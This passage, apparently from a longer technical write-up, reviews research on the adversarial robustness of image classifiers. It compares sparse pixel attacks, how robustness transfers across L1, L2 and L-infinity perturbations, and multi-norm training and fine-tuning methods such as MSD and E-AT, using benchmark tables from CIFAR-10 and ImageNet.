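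### How much of the gap depends on the attack?

Sparse-RS alone finds almost all the successful attacks on the 20-step networks. Adding sAA's gradient attacks to Sparse-RS lowers the accuracy of 20-step sTRADES with the additions by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. It lowers the accuracy of Fast-LS-L0 by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, 4.4 on ImageNet-100 and 12.0 on GTSRB. Under Sparse-RS alone, Fast-LS-L0 is within 1.4 points of 20-step sTRADES with the additions on all four datasets.

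Training with 20 steps may make a network genuinely more resistant to gradient attacks, or it may make the gradient misleading, so that these attacks miss perturbations that would fool the network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found misleading gradients in plain 20-step sAT and sTRADES networks, which favours the second explanation. If so, sAA overstates the advantage of 20-step training.

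The same paper introduces a stronger attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient to choose candidate pixels to swap and keeps a swap only if it improves the attack, as measured by the loss. GRS was stronger than sAA or within one point of it in 17 of 18 combinations of network and budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and significantly stronger in eight. The CIFAR-10 networks included 20-step sAT and sTRADES but not Fast-LS-L0, so a stronger attack could narrow or widen the gap between 63.0% and 65.5%.

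## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to another?

Robustness carries over only partly, and how much depends on both the perturbation used in training and the one used in the attack. L1 training protects fairly well against L2 attacks and somewhat against pixel attacks, but L-infinity training gives little protection against L1 or pixel attacks. The shapes of the sets of allowed perturbations explain much of this pattern.

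### How the L1 and L0 threat models overlap

The L1 ball is the convex hull of the perturbations that change one feature by the full budget, so every perturbation in the ball is a weighted average of these. In the earlier four-pixel example, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is the average of four perturbations that each change a single pixel by 0.4. A linear classifier that is robust to all four is also robust to their average.

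The box constraint keeps each feature between 0 and 1, so a perturbation can't put the usual L1 budget of 12 into a single feature. If every feature of an image is 0 or 1, the allowed L1 perturbations are the convex hull of those that completely flip up to 12 features. Because no feature can change by more than 1, an L1 budget of 12 covers every change to up to 12 features, or four RGB pixels. Maini and colleagues justified training against L1 instead of L0 on the grounds that, under the box constraint, the L1 ball contains the L0 ball of the same radius.

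At the usual test budgets, a 20-pixel attack can have an L1 size of up to 60, five times the L1 budget. Setting its 60 features to 0 or 1 at random still gives an average L1 size of 30. But an L1 attack can make a tiny change to every pixel, so neither threat model contains the other.

A linear classifier also shows why a model can be robust to one of L1 and L-infinity attacks without being robust to the other. Suppose its score for the correct class leads by a margin m, and there is no box constraint. The classifier resists L-infinity attacks of size 8/255 if the absolute values of its weights add up to less than about 32m, but one feature may have nearly all of that weight. An L1 attacker can then change the prediction by changing that feature by slightly more than 1/32. The classifier resists L1 attacks of size 12 if every weight is below m/12 in absolute value, but all 3,072 weights may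 be close to this limit. An L-infinity attack of size 8/255 can then reduce the lead by about 8m.

### L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein ran L1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 networks from other research groups. An L-infinity-trained network kept 4.9% accuracy and an L2-trained one 26.9%. Three networks trained against several norms kept 46.5%, 46.8% and 51.9%. The first two are ResNet-50s, but the others have different architectures. Training data also varied, although one L-infinity-trained network with 500,000 extra images still kept only 8.3%.

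A weak attack can make robustness seem to carry over when it doesn't. Croce and Hein list another L-infinity-trained network whose L1 accuracy had been reported as 59.6%. L1-AutoAttack lowered it to 7.6%.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) provides a fairer comparison by training the same architecture, a WideResNet-28-10, against each norm. The table gives each model's CIFAR-10 accuracy at the usual budgets. "All three" is the share of images classified correctly under the attacks in all three norms. The last column shows accuracy under Sparse-RS, a random-search pixel attack, with a budget of 18 pixels.

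| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three | 18 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 52.0% | 59.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| L2 | 35.9% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 31.3% | 13.2% |
| L1 | 30.7% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |

The L1-trained network comes within six points of the L2-trained one under L2 attacks, but the L2-trained network trails the L1-trained one by more than 25 points under L1 attacks. Architecture also matters, as L2 training gave the smaller PreAct ResNet-18 only 25.3% accuracy under L1 attacks.

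### Pixel attacks

Zhong and Liu tested existing CIFAR-10 networks with sAA, allowing it to change up to 20 pixels per image. Four L-infinity-trained networks kept 5.3% to 6.7% accuracy, four L2-trained networks kept 4.9% to 14.1%, and two L1-trained networks kept 16.8% and 16.9%. The best L2-trained network was a WideResNet-28-10, while both L1-trained networks were PreAct ResNet-18s. Among PreAct ResNet-18s, accuracy was 5.3% with L-infinity training, 7.2% with L2 and about 17% with L1.

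Zhong and Liu suggest that L1 training helps most against L0 attacks because the L1 norm is the tightest convex approximation of L0 and because L1 attacks produce fairly sparse perturbations. However, 20-step L0 training reaches more than twice the accuracy of L1 training.

The 40.9% in the table above is much higher than 17% partly because it comes from a weaker test. Sparse-RS alone reduced the accuracy of one of Zhong and Liu's L1-trained networks to 25.0%, and the rest of sAA lowered it to 16.9%. The slightly smaller pixel budget and the larger network probably account for some of the remaining difference.

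Training against the same norm used in testing does not ensure robustness if the training attack is weak. Two networks trained with PGD₀, the older L0 attack that often gets stuck, had only 2.4% and 4.5% accuracy under sAA, lower than any of the four L-infinity-trained networks.

Zhong and Liu's main comparison does not include L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks on L0-trained networks. For a linear classifier, L0 robustness should carry over fairly well to L1, because the strongest L1 perturbation at a budget of 12 pushes about 25 features to their limits, and a 20-pixel attack can make at least 20 of those changes. But real networks may be more vulnerable to small changes spread over thousands of features, which L0 training never includes.

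Zhong and Liu tested L0-trained networks against patches, which are square blocks of changed pixels. The sTRADES network kept 46.7% accuracy when the attack could change two 3-by-3 patches, compared with 72.3% for a network trained on such patches. They interpret the gap as weakness against an unfamiliar type of perturbation.

But two 3-by-3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so all of these perturbations also fit within the 20-pixel budget. The network's true robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore can't be higher than 46.7%, although its accuracy under sAA was 61.7%. The difference is much larger on ImageNet-100, where an sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy under sAA at 200 pixels but only 10.0% against two 10-by-10 patches, which together contain at most 200 pixels.

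An attack restricted to patches has far fewer pixel arrangements to search, which may explain why it finds perturbations that the general attack misses. The sAA results for other L0-trained networks could be too high for the same reason.

### Training against several norms at once

The simplest way to train against L1, L2 and L-infinity together is to run three separate attacks on every image. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two versions of this. MAX trains on whichever perturbation causes the highest loss, and AVG trains on all three.

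Maini and colleagues combined the attacks into one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed image.
2. Take a separate step for each norm, and project each result onto that norm's ball.
3. Compute the loss for the three results and continue from the one with the highest loss.

The perturbation can therefore switch between norms during the attack. Each iteration needs three forward passes but only one backward pass, so training takes about twice as long as for a single norm.

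On CIFAR-10, MSD reached 53.0% accuracy under L1 attacks with the same network and number of epochs as the failed L1-only run. Under attacks in all three norms, MSD reached 47.0%, AVG 40.6% and MAX 34.9%. Stronger attacks and a slightly larger L-infinity budget later lowered MSD's 47.0% to 41.4%. When Croce and Hein retrained the methods for the fine-tuning paper, MSD no longer led MAX, with 43.9% against 44.0%.

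In the same paper, Croce and Hein introduced a cheaper method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT). Each batch uses either an L1 or an L-infinity attack, and training never uses L2 attacks. A linear classifier again explains why this can work. For weights w and a margin m, robustness to the two attacks requires

max |wᵢ| < m/ε₁ and Σ |wᵢ| < m/ε∞.

The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights. The L2 length of w is therefore less than m/√(ε₁ε∞), which makes the classifier robust to L2 attacks up to a budget of √(ε₁ε∞). With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the L2 budget is about 0.61, more than the usual 0.5.

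The experiments support the argument, even though neural networks aren't linear. During MAX training, the L2 attack almost never caused the highest loss. Croce and Hein also varied the L1 and L-infinity budgets while keeping their product fixed, and the resulting networks had similar L2 robustness.

The next table compares the methods on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs.

| Method | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three | 18 pixels | Time per epoch |
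|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 45.4% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 45.1% | 39.7% | 2,771 s |
| MAX | 48.4% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 35.1% | 2,479 s |
| MSD | 48.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 1,554 s |
| E-AT | 46.6% | 66.2% | 56.0% | 46.4% | 39.5% | 921 s |

E-AT is within about a point of the best result under all three norms and takes little more than a third as long as MAX. Its higher L1 accuracy may come from training with L1-APGD, since the other three methods used SLIDE. All four methods also resist 18-pixel attacks nearly as well as L1 training does, although none trained on pixel attacks.

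Recent work still finds L1 to be a weak point. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Accuracy under the worst of several norms averaged 23.5 percentage points below accuracy under L-infinity, and L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to the L-infinity-trained networks.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialized subnetworks and chooses among them for each image. It reports 18.23% accuracy under all three norms on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method, and claims the best result so far for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also trains on only L1 and L-infinity attacks, choosing one at random for each batch.

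### Fine-tuning a robust network

Croce and Hein also used E-AT to fine-tune networks that were already robust in one norm. Such a network starts out much weaker in some norms than in others, so E-AT chooses each attack with probability proportional to the network's current error under that attack. A network with 92% error under L1 attacks and 52% under L-infinity attacks would train on L1 attacks about 64% of the time.

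Three epochs on CIFAR-10 brought a PreAct ResNet-18 close to the result of full training, which took 80 epochs.

| Starting network | Clean accuracy after | L1 before | L1 after | All three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity-trained | 82.7% | 7.7% | 48.7% | 42.2% |
| L2-trained | 85.8% | 27.5% | 49.5% | 39.4% |
| L1-trained | 83.6% | 60.3% | 55.3% | 40.3% |
| Trained on clean images | 66.6% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 29.8% |
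| Random weights, full E-AT training | 81.9% | – | 53.0% | 42.4% |

The main benefit is that training large networks becomes practical. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised an L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16's accuracy under all three norms from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its accuracy under L-infinity attacks alone from 65.6% to 54.3%.

Fine-tuning against L1 alone gave even higher L1 accuracy. Croce and Hein fine-tuned for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, where the L1 budget was 255. XCiT-S is a small vision transformer.

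| Starting network | L1 before | L1 after | Original norm before | Original norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, L-infinity | 8.1% | 70.2% | 65.6% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, L2 | 34.6% | 68.9% | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L-infinity | 0.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L2 | 14.0% | 28.7% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, L-infinity | 2.7% | 33.9% | 41.7% | 25.2% |

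The fine-tuned network's 70.2% is almost ten points above the 60.3% of the earlier L1-APGD-trained network, but the fine-tuned network is much larger and used extra training images. After fine-tuning, the L-infinity-trained network was slightly ahead of the L2-trained one despite starting with much lower L1 accuracy, so initial L1 robustness is evidently a poor guide to which network will fine-tune best.

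### Does a robust start prevent the L1 collapse?

None of these fine-tuning runs collapsed, but starting from a robust model may not be the reason. The L1-only runs used L1-APGD, and training with it is also stable from random weights. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted only three epochs, whereas the collapse with ten-step SLIDE probably happened around ten epochs into training.

Fine-tuning an L-infinity-trained network with MAX, AVG and MSD reached 46% to 47% L1 accuracy, even though it used SLIDE at its default setting, the attack that caused that collapse. However, the three methods also worked from random weights. In the WideResNet comparison, they had 50.2% to 55.0% L1 accuracy after 30 epochs, the same length as the SLIDE run that collapsed.

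Training on other norms therefore seems to prevent the collapse even when the network does not start out robust. Maini and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their L1-only network failed, but their MSD network, which used the same kind of sparse L1 step, kept 46.5% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack. L2 and L-infinity attacks change many features at once, so they may supply the dense perturbations that training on sparse L1 attacks lacks.

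Starting E-AT from an already robust network saves training time. E-AT took 15 epochs to reach 49.2% L1 accuracy when it started from a network trained only on clean images, but only three to reach about the same accuracy from an L-infinity-trained network. Accuracy from the clean-trained start still rose steadily as training got longer, with no sign of a collapse.

The best evidence that starting from a robust network also makes training easier comes from handwritten digits. E-AT from random weights averaged 50.6% accuracy under all three norms, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. Five epochs of E-AT on an L2-trained network averaged 56.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The fine-tuning runs used larger perturbation budgets in training, including 14 instead of 10 for L1, and these budgets gave worse results when training from random weights. A robust start may therefore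 help with budgets that are too difficult for an untrained network. Testing whether it prevents the L1 collapse would require fine-tuning an L-infinity-trained network on SLIDE alone for well over ten epochs.
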